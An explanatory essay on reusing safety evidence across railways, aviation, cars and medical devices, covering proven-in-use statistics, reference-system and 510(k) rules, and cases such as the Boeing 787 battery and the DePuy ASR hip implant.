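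The effect of the test interval can be calculated by assuming that all the controller's failures come from hidden faults, which arise at a steady rate λ and go unnoticed until the next test. If technicians test the controller at intervals of T, the average probability that it is already broken when a train needs it is about λT/2. The supplier's figure of 5 in 10,000 with monthly tests gives λ = 0.001 per month. With tests every three months, the probability rises to 15 in 10,000, which exceeds the line's limit. Tests every two months would give 10 in 10,000 and just meet the limit.

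The brakes are the most serious problem because a loss of power stopped the old trains but could leave the new ones without emergency brakes. A relay would reverse the signal, but it needs a dependable power supply and can itself fail. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds to act and fails on 2 demands in 10,000 with monthly tests. The total delay is then 1.1 seconds, which is still acceptable. The total probability of failure is about 7 in 10,000 with monthly tests but 14 in 10,000 with tests every two months, so the two-month interval, which was just good enough without the relay, is now too long.

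Conmy and Bate advise engineers to settle design mismatches before mismatches in the argument, because a change to the design sends them back to the hazard analysis and may waste any reasoning they have already written about the old design. Once the design is stable, the engineers put the whole argument together and assess it again. If they can't resolve a mismatch, the line needs a different controller or a different train.

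### Cross-acceptance on the railways

Railway engineers use the term cross-acceptance for accepting an already approved product in a new country or setting. *Principles of Cross Acceptance in Mission Critical Systems* (Hessami, 2003) described it as a search for the fastest route from a product's "native" environment, where it has proved tolerably safe, to a "target" environment. CENELEC's guide repeats this definition almost word for word. Both assume that the two environments have "significant synergies", so that the product can move without major alterations. This is a large assumption, since engineers often still have to establish that the environments are similar.

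The process in the guide starts after the original approval of a generic product or application, and it includes a new safety case, a compliance report and a role for field tests. The guide was withdrawn in November 2018, according to EVS's *Railway applications* (2007), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, but cross-acceptance remains in EN 50129. In BSI's text of the 2026 edition, cross-acceptance is aimed at generic products and generic applications, not at any specific application. An approval for one junction depends on that junction's track layout and traffic, so it would be of little use at another.

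Cross-acceptance has spread slowly. The Institution of Railway Signal Engineers proposed it in 1992, but Coenraad (2005), in *Proposed cross-acceptance process for railway signalling systems and equipment*, found that European approval processes were still not unified. In late 2020, *Cross Acceptance of Systems and Equipment*, an article in the trade magazine Rail Engineer, said it had "not really" become the norm in Europe.

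Differences between countries' railway practices can prevent a safety case from carrying over, as the article's cases show. Ansaldo, an Italian company, supplied an interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending trains into conflict, for a line south of Manchester. If the interlocking failed, its signals went dark, whereas British practice requires them to turn red. The signals were also not bright enough for the British specification. Whether a dark signal is safe depends on what drivers have learned to do when they see one, so approval under other operating rules could not establish that the design was safe in Britain. The operating rules of the 27 countries counted in the article differ in many such ways.

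Other products moved more easily. A Bombardier train-control system developed for Pittsburgh went into service on the Madrid metro, helped by periods of shadow running, in which a new system runs alongside the old one without controlling the trains. The same system failed to win acceptance on part of the London Underground, partly because it could not meet specifications inherited from older equipment. An American interlocking that Atkins brought to Britain needed changes to fit British equipment, and approval "was not cheap", but the earlier approval made the work easier. The article gives no figures for the savings, and a handful of cases cannot show how often cross-acceptance succeeds.

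Another obstacle is that a railway needs full details of existing software to rely on it, and suppliers are reluctant to provide them. Under the FAA's circular, the regulator reviews the software and issues a letter, which partly avoids this problem. But the integrator then depends on the developer to have listed every condition that matters, and has less chance of finding one that the developer missed.

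### From a train to an aircraft

The examples so far mostly stay within one industry. OPENCOSS, a European research project with 17 partners from 9 countries, tried to make reuse between industries more systematic. Its researchers built a common vocabulary of general terms, such as "activity", "objective" and "artefact", that they could apply to any safety standard. They then drew up mappings between standards. Attwood (2013), presenting the project, described the mappings as information about similarities and differences that helps users make decisions.

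*An Industrial Experience in Cross Domain Assurance Projects* (Ruiz, Larrucea and colleagues, 2015) describes how the French company Thales Avionics and the Spanish research centre Tecnalia tried such a mapping on a real product. The product was a computing platform, made up of a computer and its operating system. Engineers had developed it for railways under the software standard EN 50128, and Thales wanted to use it in aircraft, where software has to comply with DO-178. The aim was to produce the plans, technical documents and compliance records that an aviation authority would need, reusing as much of the railway material as possible.

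The method had four steps:

1. The team described both standards in the same software model, so that it could compare their requirements.
2. It drew an "equivalence map" between them, covering both the activities that engineers must carry out and the documents they must produce.
3. It traced each railway objective to the aviation objectives and combined the results into a single set of requirements for claiming equivalent safety.
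4. It applied this set to the platform and listed the activities that were still missing for aviation approval.

Ruiz and colleagues found that 27.75% of the items in the standards matched fully, 53% matched partly and 19.23% did not match at all. Some of the gaps arise because the two industries do the same work at different levels. For example, the railway software standard includes validation, while aviation validates the aircraft or system as a whole. Aviation also covers maintenance in its rules for continued airworthiness rather than in the software standard. Other gaps reflect different priorities. The aviation software standard, DO-178, puts more weight on transition criteria, which state when a project may move from one stage to the next, and on derived requirements, which arise during design rather than directly from a higher-level requirement.

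The partial matches are the largest group and probably the hardest to handle. An engineer can reuse a document for a fully matched item and start from scratch where there is no match, but for a partial match has to work out which part is missing. The percentages also weight every item equally, whether it concerns the format of a plan or the testing of the code.

Ruiz and colleagues also measured the effort their approach saves over the traditional one, in which engineers work out the equivalences by hand from the railway documents and then write the aviation documents. They report effort savings of about 26.95% based on their experience and of 54.4% when using their approach. They also state that only 41.5% of the total effort of assurance and certification was open to improvement in this way, so the 54.4% saving cannot be a share of the total. If it applies to the part that was open to improvement,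 it comes to about 22.6% of the total (0.544 × 0.415).

A saving of that size would still be valuable. Ruiz López cites an estimate that producing certification evidence for aviation software costs $50 to $100 per line of code. However, the savings were measured on a single product by the people who designed the method. The result was a set of documents to present for certification, so the figures cover the cost of preparing a case, not whether an authority accepted it. The map also needs updating when the standards change. The 2026 edition of EN 50129 refers to a newer software standard, EN 50716, so a team repeating the exercise today would have to compare the standards again.

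### Reusing the qualification of tools

Engineers may find it easier to reuse evidence about their tools. A compiler that introduces an error into a program, or a test tool that misses one, can make the finished machine unsafe. Safety standards therefore require engineers to qualify such tools, which means showing that they are trustworthy enough for their task. In *Enabling Cross-domain Reuse of Tool Qualification Certification Artefacts*, Gallina, Kashiyarandi and colleagues aim to let engineers reuse this evidence across industries.

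Their work is part of a wider effort in the European SafeCer project, which looked mainly at DO-178, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. Ruiz and colleagues report that these standards' requirements for tools overlap widely. The project's approach was to combine the requirements of several standards, define a development process that meets them at the relevant integrity levels, and then adapt the tool's documents to each standard.

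It makes sense that tools would transfer better than components. A compiler translates code on an office computer, whether the program will control a car or an aircraft, so the conditions in which the vehicle operates don't affect it. Its qualification still has limits, because a compiler tested with one processor and one group of settings may make different errors with others. A tool that searches code for timing errors may also be adequate for a machine that has a second to react but inadequate for one that has a millisecond. The wide overlap between standards shows how much documentation engineers could reuse, but it doesn't show how many errors the tools would miss in a new industry.

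### Why integrity levels do not convert

Each integrity level results from a hazard analysis of a particular system, although levels look comparable across industries because they all rise with the risk.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012) explains why car makers could not apply IEC 61508 directly. The general standard was written for equipment such as an industrial plant, where engineers can often add a separate safety system to reduce the risk. In a car, safety often depends on the ordinary control system itself. Car makers also have to validate a design before mass production, while plant builders can validate theirs after installation. ISO 26262 therefore has its own scheme, which rates each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how likely the car is to be in a situation where the event could happen, and how well the people involved could control it.

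The last factor has no counterpart in many other schemes. Suppose a fault in a steering aid could kill and could happen in everyday driving, but most drivers could still keep the car on the road. Under ISO 26262, this gives ASIL C. If the same steering aid is used in a car with nobody at the wheel, no one can correct the fault, and the rating becomes ASIL D. The steering aid's old level is then too low, even though the component and the rating scale are the same.

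Industries also count harm differently. Ruiz López notes that only some standards distinguish between a few deaths and many, and that some rank damage to property or the environment alongside injuries. Two functions can therefore share a level on one scale and have different levels on another. A table that converts the first scale to the second can't be correct for both functions unless it also accounts for the accidents behind the levels.

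The difficulty is greater for software because a level does not represent a measured failure rate. According to the comparison of six industries' standards that Ruiz López summarizes, a level cannot establish the probability of software failure or of leftover faults under any of the standards. A level determines how developers must specify, build and check the program, and these requirements differ between standards. Strict reviews under one standard do not make up for a kind of test that only the other requires.

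The practical alternative is to ignore the component's old level at first. The hazard analysis of the new system determines which level its function needs, and the engineers then compare that level's requirements with what the developers did. Sometimes the new industry has already agreed to such a comparison. BSI's text of EN 50129, for example, requires no further evaluation against the general standard once a signalling system complies with the relevant railway standards. This agreement covers only railway signalling and doesn't make the two sets of standards interchangeable for a factory or an aircraft.

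### Equivalent documents and equivalent safety

When two standards require the same kind of document, engineers won't have to produce it twice, but its contents may not be true of the new system. For example, both railway and aviation engineers have to test software against its requirements, so a map between the standards would correctly record a match. But if the railway's requirements never included restarting the computer within 50 milliseconds and the aircraft's do, a complete set of passed railway tests contains no evidence about restarting.

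Some evidence carries over fairly well. If a reviewer has checked every line of a program for a certain coding error, the program is free of that error in both a train and an aircraft, as long as the review was sound and nobody has changed the code. Evidence of how carefully developers worked is valuable for the same reason. Evidence that the program does the right thing carries over less well, because the right behavior depends on the machine around it. An equivalence map helps engineers collect the evidence, but they still have to test whether the component's existing guarantees meet the new system's needs and whether the component introduces new hazards.

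Familiar names for functions can hide this difference. Conmy and Bate suggest organising component arguments around high-level functions such as braking and steering, because they then fit more easily into the argument for a new system of the same kind. They warn against doing so across domains, because braking and steering in trains, planes and cars are only superficially similar. The hazards, environments and tolerances differ so much that comparing the functions directly is "potentially dangerous". They restrict their method to similar systems and leave reuse between railways and avionics to future work.

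A safety argument about "loss of braking" could have the same layout for a car, a train and an aircraft but need almost entirely different evidence for each. A car driver steers continuously and can swerve around an obstacle, while a train follows the rails and its driver can only slow down. An aircraft steers with its wheels on the ground and with its wings and tail in the air. Its wheel brakes are useless in flight, but after landing, a brake that fails to release can burst a tyre, and a failure to brake can send the aircraft off the runway.

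A computing platform's records can mislead in the same way, even though the platform doesn't brake or steer. They could show, correctly and completely, that the computer shuts down whenever it detects an internal fault, which may suit a train but not an aircraft in flight.

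## How much is a good service record worth in a new setting?

Suppose an underground railway's emergency-stop controllers have run for years without a dangerous failure. A commuter line that wants to buy them may find this record more persuasive than any paperwork about how the supplier developed them. Engineers call a component "proven in use" when they rely on such a record. They usually do so because a user knows an instrument well but nobody has assessed it under the IEC 61508 standards, according to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023). According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), engineers need the argument when they want to use an existing product in a different environment from the one it was developed for. The record is also hardest to interpret then, because it reflects both the quality of the component and the way its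 previous owners used it, and the new owner may use it differently.

### Three sets of rules

The usual way to show under IEC 61508 that a component is free enough of systematic faults is to develop it according to the standard. As the chip maker Analog Devices explains in *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a component developed without following the standard can instead take the proven-in-use route, which relies on a long record of operation. Anyone who takes this route must analyse the impact of every difference between the old and new operating environments. The standard doesn't list the differences that matter, but Analog Devices suggests the temperature range, clock speed, power supply and spread of input values.

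The credit for a good record is also limited. According to the automation company Omron, it cannot replace the requirements on hardware architecture, on calculating the rate of random dangerous failures, or on how the system behaves when it detects a fault. An IEC (2016) specification for existing software covers proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adds that the software must be a completely identical binary with a history of, for example, a year or more, which rules out retraining a machine-learning component during that time.

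Under ISO 26262, the component can come from another car model, another safety-related industry or a general catalogue, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. The applicant must show that its rate of incidents in the field is below a target set by the ASIL, which is one per billion hours for ASIL D. The worked example in ISO's guideline covers the definition of the component and an analysis of changes before the target values.

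In aviation, DO-178C sets no such numbers. Applicants agree the terms with the certification authority case by case. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a report for the FAA, describes what the authority will look for. The service period must be long enough, the operating environment must be the same or similar, and the product must be stable, with few problem reports or modifications. The applicant must show that the old use exercised the software in all its operating modes and with the relevant combinations of inputs. Code that was inactive during the service period must remain inactive in the new aircraft. Under a related standard for air traffic systems, if the old installation stopped some abnormal inputs from reaching the software, the applicant must show that the new installation will stop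 them too, or test the software with those inputs.

Few records meet these conditions. Mutuel and colleagues turned the conditions into decision diagrams and found that most paths ended in discarding the service history. At the time, the industry used service experience only for hardware at DAL D, the level for minor failures, and not for software.

European aviation guidance counts off-the-shelf hardware's service in other industries as evidence, but gives much less weight to hours outside safety applications. A part for a DAL A function needs at least two years of use and more than a million hours in aircraft or other safety applications, such as railways and medicine. Only 100,000 of those hours are needed if the part has also run for more than 10 million hours in fields such as banking or telecommunications.

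### How much a clean record proves

The basic calculation assumes that dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). If λ were high enough to make this probability less than 5%, a clean record would be unlikely. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3. After n failure-free hours, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n per hour.

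Three million failure-free hours give an upper limit of one failure per million hours. The component may be far better than that, but the record can't show it. One failure in the same period would raise the limit to about 1.6 failures per million hours.

Analog Devices uses this calculation to explain the figures in the standards. IEC 61508 requires 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%, to claim a rate of one failure in 10 million hours, the strict end of the SIL 2 range. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, so 12 million hours are enough for the same rate. A car component with exactly that record would fall short in a factory, because IEC 61508 allows less risk that a good record is due to luck. At 95% confidence, 12 million hours support a claim of only one failure in 4 million hours.

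The highest levels of safety require more service hours than anyone can collect. In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition must have a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that from service alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. The million hours in the European hardware guidance support a limit of only 3 in a million per hour, 3,000 times too high, so they can only supplement other evidence.

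Some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour or cycle, as Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Such requirements had prompted them to examine, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), whether anyone could show that software met them. They concluded that failure-free testing alone would take an infeasible amount of time, and that conclusion still stands. Standards only partly reflect it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 systems, while another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

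The hours themselves may also be wrong. Analog Devices lists several ways this can happen:

- Some of the units sold may be sitting in storage as spares.
- A backup system may hide failures of the main one.
- Users restart a machine after a software glitch and never report it.
- A thousand units that run for a thousand hours each add up to a million hours, but none of them has run long enough to show wear.

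Some engineers recommend that manufacturers who fix a fault count only the service hours since the fix, which is at least a consistent rule. Counting the earlier hours as failure-free because the fault is now gone would overstate the evidence.

### When the mix of conditions changes

The 3/n limit applies only to the use that produced the record. This restriction may be minor for hardware that wears at a similar rate everywhere, but it is serious for software. A programming error has no effect until some input reaches it, so how often the machine fails depends on how often that input occurs. Schäbe and Braband insist that only the physical system running the software can fail, not the software itself.

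Engineers describe the use of a system by its operational profile, which gives the share of time, or of demands, that falls under each kind of condition. Suppose condition i made up a share pᵢ of the old use and makes up a share qᵢ of the new use, and the failure rate within that condition is λᵢ in both. Then:

old rate = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + …

new rate = q₁λ₁ + q₂λ₂ + …

Each term in the new sum is qᵢ/pᵢ times the matching term in the old one, so the new total is at most the old total times the largest such ratio. It equals that maximum if all the failures happen in the condition whose share grew by the largest factor.

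Suppose the underground trains have run for 3 million hours without failure, 1% of them in rain on the open track to the depot. The table applies the bound to several possible commuter lines. The figures are illustrative.

| New line | Largest ratio q/p | 95% limit on dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rain for 1% of the time, as before | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |
| Rain for 5% | 5 | 1 in 200,000 hours |
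| Rain for 20% | 20 | 1 in 50,000 hours |
| Rain for 20%, snow for 1% | Unlimited | None |

We can check the result for 20% rain using only the hours in rain, because the 2.97 million dry hours don't affect this worst case. The old trains ran in rain for only 30,000 hours, which limits the failure rate in rain to 3/30,000, or one in 10,000 hours. If the new trains spend a fifth of their time in rain, their overall failure rate could be as high as one in 50,000 hours.

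Snow is different because no old train ever ran in it. A controller with the same clean record could still fail within minutes of the first snowfall, and more hours in the tunnel would not help rule that out. The operator would have to test the controller in snow, stop running trains when it snows, or find a physical reason why snow cannot affect the controller, such as a sealed and heated cabinet.

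These limits are worst cases, not predictions. If the controller's only faults showed up in dry conditions, the rainy line would have slightly fewer failures than the underground. The record cannot show which case applies.

The same arithmetic shows that new testing would do the most good in rain. To restore the limit of one in a million for the line with 20% rain, the supplier would need either another 57 million hours of ordinary underground service or another 570,000 failure-free hours in rain, which it could collect by running 65 controllers under water sprays for a year. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a related method for testing AI systems. Engineers model how often each class of situation will occur in use, then re-weight existing test results to match. Old tests can then be used for a new profile, except for classes of situation that were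 never tested.

All of this depends on someone having recorded the conditions. If the underground's logs show only total hours, nobody can tell whether it rained for 1% of them or none. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines this problem for driverless cars, where missing detail in the operating records limits the reliability claims they can support.

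Engineers also need to check the assumption that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. "Rain" near the depot might mean drizzle at walking pace, while on the commuter line it could mean a downpour at full speed. Dividing rain into finer conditions makes the assumption more plausible, but the limit gets worse because each condition has fewer old hours behind it, and some will have none. Statistics cannot settle how finely to divide the conditions, because that depends on knowing what can make the component fail.

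### Adding other knowledge to the record

Engineers usually know more about a component than its hours of service. They may have analysed its design, proved parts of its software correct or built it under a strict process. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the service record, but it normally requires a complete "prior", a probability for every possible failure rate, assigned before considering the record. Few engineers could justify a complete prior, and choosing one for convenience can make the result too optimistic.

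Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from an assessor, who makes only one or two limited statements, for example that the failure rate is 90% likely to be at most one in 10 million hours. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, call the failure probability in such a statement, here the one in 10 million, an "engineering goal".

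Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10 million hours, and the claim is that it is no higher than one in a million. The most pessimistic prior consistent with the assessor's confidence puts 90% of the probability exactly at one in 10 million and the other 10% just above one in a million. Under this prior, about 830,000 failure-free hours raise confidence in the claim from 90% to 95%. The 3/n rule, which uses no prior knowledge, would require 3 million.

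When a component moves to a new setting, the assessor's 90% prior confidence has to refer to that setting. A proof that unchanged code is free of a certain error can support this confidence because it still holds there, but years of use in a tunnel can't. If the move lowers that confidence to 50%, the required hours rise to about 3.3 million, and all of them must come from use that represents the new setting.

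Researchers have developed these methods largely with driverless cars in mind. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) starts from the finding that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion. Even with no fatal accidents in 20 million road miles, the 3/n rule would only give an upper bound of 15 per 100 million miles on the fatality rate. The simulated miles are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulation can be trusted.

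*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the testing to a feasible amount if confidence in the car is already fairly high. The method also requires all the testing to use the same version of the software, which is difficult for companies that update their cars often. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied the trend in disengagements (when a human driver takes over) during 51 months of Waymo's road tests. They used models of how reliability changes as developers correct faults, and they recommend using such models to help plan tests, provided their accuracy is checked. A trend from one city's roads would still be a weak basis for predicting how the cars will perform in a snowier city.

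The usual calculation also assumes that tests are independent, but a thousand nearly identical emergency stops provide less information than a thousand varied ones. Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows for the chance that one failed run makes the next more likely to fail, and gives a theorem for checking how far confidence depends on assuming independence. It uses a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, as set for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The ordinary calculation requires about 46,000 test demands without a failure for 99% confidence that a system meets that target.

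When the whole system has no record, engineers can sometimes derive a limit from its parts. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) combines independent, failure-free tests of software components into a conservative limit for the system they form, and calculates how best to divide the tests among the components. This is useful when old components are combined in a new way, but the tests of each component still have to represent the demands the new system will make on it.

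### The Boeing 787 battery

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries overheated on two Boeing 787 airliners, one in Boston and one in Japan, and aviation authorities grounded the fleet. The safety assessment for the battery had relied on a service record from another industry. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes in its final report how the companies made their estimate.

Boeing had classified the venting of smoke or gas from the battery without fire as a hazardous event and required its probability to be below one in 10 million. The battery's eight cells were new, so their Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had no service data for them. It instead used data from about 14,000 large lithium-ion cells it had made for industrial use, which had a similar design and manufacturing process. None of them had vented or otherwise failed. GS Yuasa used statistical methods to derive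 a failure rate from this record and adjusted it for differences in capacity. Boeing used the result to predict that cell venting would happen about once in 10 million flight hours.

Both 2013 events happened within the fleet's first 52,000 hours of service. At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the grounding stopped the count just after the second event, but even the 95% lower limit on the rate is nearly 70 times the prediction. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the Japanese event, later counted three cases of cell heating in less than 250,000 flight hours, at least 120 times the prediction.

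More industrial hours would not necessarily have exposed the error. By the 3/n rule, showing that an eight-cell battery fails no more than once in 10 million hours requires 240 million cell-hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells could accumulate in about two years of continuous use. The weak point was applying the industrial cells' record to the aircraft cells. GS Yuasa justified this by arguing that a cell's failure rate depends more on its mechanical design and manufacture than on its materials. It acknowledged some difference in chemistry but argued that this could change the effects of a failure, not its probability. The argument was close to a comparison with an approved product, since the cells with the service record were not the ones in the aircraft.

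The companies also assumed that the conditions of use were similar, but the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two duty cycles and environments. Unlike an industrial battery on the ground, an aircraft battery goes through repeated changes of altitude. It may also have to deliver a very high current in the cold to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. When investigators simulated such starts, a poor connection in one cell reached 157 °C, although the battery's maximum approved temperature was 70 °C. In terms of the profile bound, nobody had shown that the industrial cells had spent any time in these conditions.

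The new conditions may not have caused the failures. The NTSB concluded that an internal short circuit in one cell started the Boston fire, and found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could introduce defects that lead to short circuits. It wrote only that higher stresses in the aircraft could have accelerated failures or produced new kinds. Whatever the cause, the estimate depended on a similarity that the companies had assumed without examining it.

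Tests of the 787 battery itself had given more direct warnings than the industrial record. A development version caught fire during a charging test in 2006, and a cell in another vented during a test of the aircraft's electrical system in 2009. The companies changed the design after each event. Neither these tests, which involved unusual charging conditions, nor the industrial use of the cells was a fair sample of airline service.

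The assessment also underestimated how bad a failure could be. In 2006, GS Yuasa short-circuited one cell of a development battery by driving a nail through it, and the neighbouring cells did not vent. Boeing took this single test as evidence that overheating would not spread. But the battery was not electrically grounded as it would be in the aircraft, and the test was run at a typical flight temperature. In a later test at the maximum operating temperature, all the cells vented.

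The NTSB thought Boeing and its suppliers should have compared the two uses in a structured analysis backed by testing. Guidance that Boeing had adopted recommended extra caution, in the analysis or the design, where critical data could not be fully justified. Reviewers from Boeing and the FAA had also missed the problem. Boeing's redesign reduced the chance of a short circuit and enclosed the battery in a steel box intended to protect the aircraft even if every cell overheated. The box makes the aircraft's safety depend much less on estimates of how often a cell will fail.

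## When is resemblance to an approved product enough?

GS Yuasa argued, in effect, that its aircraft battery cells were similar enough to its industrial cells to have the same failure rate. Some regulators accept this kind of argument by law. A European railway can show that a new system is safe by comparing it with one already in service, and most medical devices in the United States reach the market because they resemble an existing device. The two sets of rules require different kinds of resemblance, and the medical rules have been in use long enough to show what can go wrong.

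### The railway test

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers significant changes to railways. Whoever proposes the change, such as a train operator or a manufacturer, first identifies the hazards. The proposer can then show that each risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a "reference system", or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessor checks the work.

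A reference system must meet four criteria:

1. It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
2. Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
3. Its operational conditions are similar.
4. Its environmental conditions are similar.

If the reference system meets all four, the proposer may treat the risks from the hazards it covers as acceptable. Where the new system deviates from the reference, the proposer has to show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference system or one of the other two methods. The proposer can't use the comparison to accept the risk from a hazard that the reference system doesn't cover.

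By these criteria, the industrial cells could not have served as a reference for the 787 battery, because nobody had shown that the conditions of use were similar. An underground train would be a doubtful reference for a train on an open-air line, although the regulation does not define "similar". The proposer might argue that the two lines are similar enough overall and treat the open air as a deviation, but would still have to address the hazard of leaves on the rails.

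The regulation is stricter about reusing the conclusion of an earlier assessment. Once an assessor has accepted a system, a second assessor may not question the first one's report. This applies only if the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, not merely similar ones, and both assessments used equivalent criteria for acceptable risk.

### The medical test

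In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under a 1976 law that divides them into three classes. Toothbrushes are in class I, infusion pumps in class II and high-risk devices in class III. The manufacturer of a class III device normally needs premarket approval and must show independently that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer compares the new device with a "predicate device" already legally on the market, and the FDA decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent".

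The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) states that a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, and the differences must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".

One of the FDA's examples illustrates the last phrase. A manufacturer compares a knee implant that has a new coating with an older knee implant that has a different one. The FDA wants to know whether the coating is compatible with the body and whether it affects how firmly the implant stays in place. Both questions apply to the old coating too, so the new implant can stay on the 510(k) route, but the manufacturer may need new data to answer them. The manufacturer may also cite a hip implant that already has the new coating, but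 only to support its test methods, not as a predicate. The FDA also rejects "split predicates", where a manufacturer relies on one device to show the same intended use and on another, which has a different use, to show the same technology.

| | Railway reference system | 510(k) predicate device |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Similar functions and interfaces | Same intended use |
| Technology | No separate criterion, but the proposer must show that any deviation leaves the system at least as safe | Same, or different without raising different questions and with evidence of equal safety and effectiveness |
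| Conditions of use | Similar operation and environment | Considered as part of intended use; a new disease or patient group does not always make the use new |
| Record | Proven acceptably safe in use and still approvable | Legally marketed; no minimum service record |

The medical test is stricter than the railway test about function and more explicit about technology, but it puts less weight on operating conditions and, above all, on the existing product's safety record. A medical device can't serve as a predicate if the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. A voluntary recall by the manufacturer does not disqualify it.

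The FDA says it relies partly on its earlier finding of reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe and effective. Critics reply that for many predicates, nobody established this directly. The predicate may have qualified by comparison with an older device, and that device by comparison with one sold before 1976. A new device can then be as safe as its predicate without anyone knowing how safe either device is.

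### How small differences add up

Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of patients with a certain hip implant need a repeat operation within five years, and that the rate for the manufacturer's new version is one-tenth higher, at 3.3%. A trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. No manufacturer is likely to run a trial that large, so the two versions will appear equivalent. Each later version could then use the one before it as its predicate and be one-tenth worse again.

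| Version | Repeat operations within five years | Compared with its predicate | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | – | – |
| 5th successor | 4.8% | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 10th successor | 7.8% | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 15th successor | 12.5% | 1.1 times | 4.2 times |

A trial comparing the 15th successor with the original would need only about 120 patients in each group, but the rules do not require one, because the original is no longer the predicate. Manufacturers usually intend each new version to be an improvement, so there is no reason to expect real devices to decline this steadily. If they did, a fixed limit of, say, 5% would eventually stop the decline, but comparisons with the previous version would not.

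The intended patients can also change gradually, from inactive 80-year-olds to active 50-year-olds who put far more strain on the joint. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, attributes predicate creep to unclear definitions of "intended use" and "indications for use". Over time, loose readings of these terms have let the FDA clear greatly altered or even novel devices as equivalent to established ones.

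The railway regulation has a partial safeguard against this. When proposers decide whether a change is significant enough to need the full risk process, they must consider all recent safety-related changes that they judged insignificant. The requirement for a service record also slows the chain, since each system must be proven in use before it can help justify the next.

The FDA can clear a medical device because it resembles an earlier one, called a predicate, and that device can then serve as a predicate itself before there is long-term evidence about how well it works. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. On average, the newest predicate each device cited was 3.6 years old, so many predicates were too new for anyone to know their five-year failure rate.

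### A hip implant and a surgical mesh

The DePuy ASR XL was a metal-on-metal hip implant, in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA documents to trace its predicates, their predicates, and so on. They found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 socket components.

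Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery at a high rate. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010, the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate of repeat surgery at about 13%, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

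There had been an earlier warning. DePuy introduced the ASR in 2003 as a resurfacing implant, which caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. According to a timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian registry was reporting high rates of repeat surgery by 2007. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian registry figures showing a repeat surgery rate of 10.9% within five years for the resurfacing version, against 4% for other resurfacing implants. The railway test would have required someone to examine this kind of record.

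Metal-on-metal hips were class III devices, so Congress had intended them to go through premarket approval. The law let some older class III types use the 510(k) route temporarily, until the FDA reclassified them or called for premarket approval applications. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for these decisions, but 19 types were still using the exception at the end of 2012. The ASR XL is therefore better evidence against clearing high-risk implants by comparison than against the 510(k) route as a whole.

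The length of a device's ancestry doesn't prove much by itself either. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* found that many devices cleared in 2020 had only one or two predicates, yet the network went back to the earliest dates in the database. Plenty of devices that work well must also have long ancestries.

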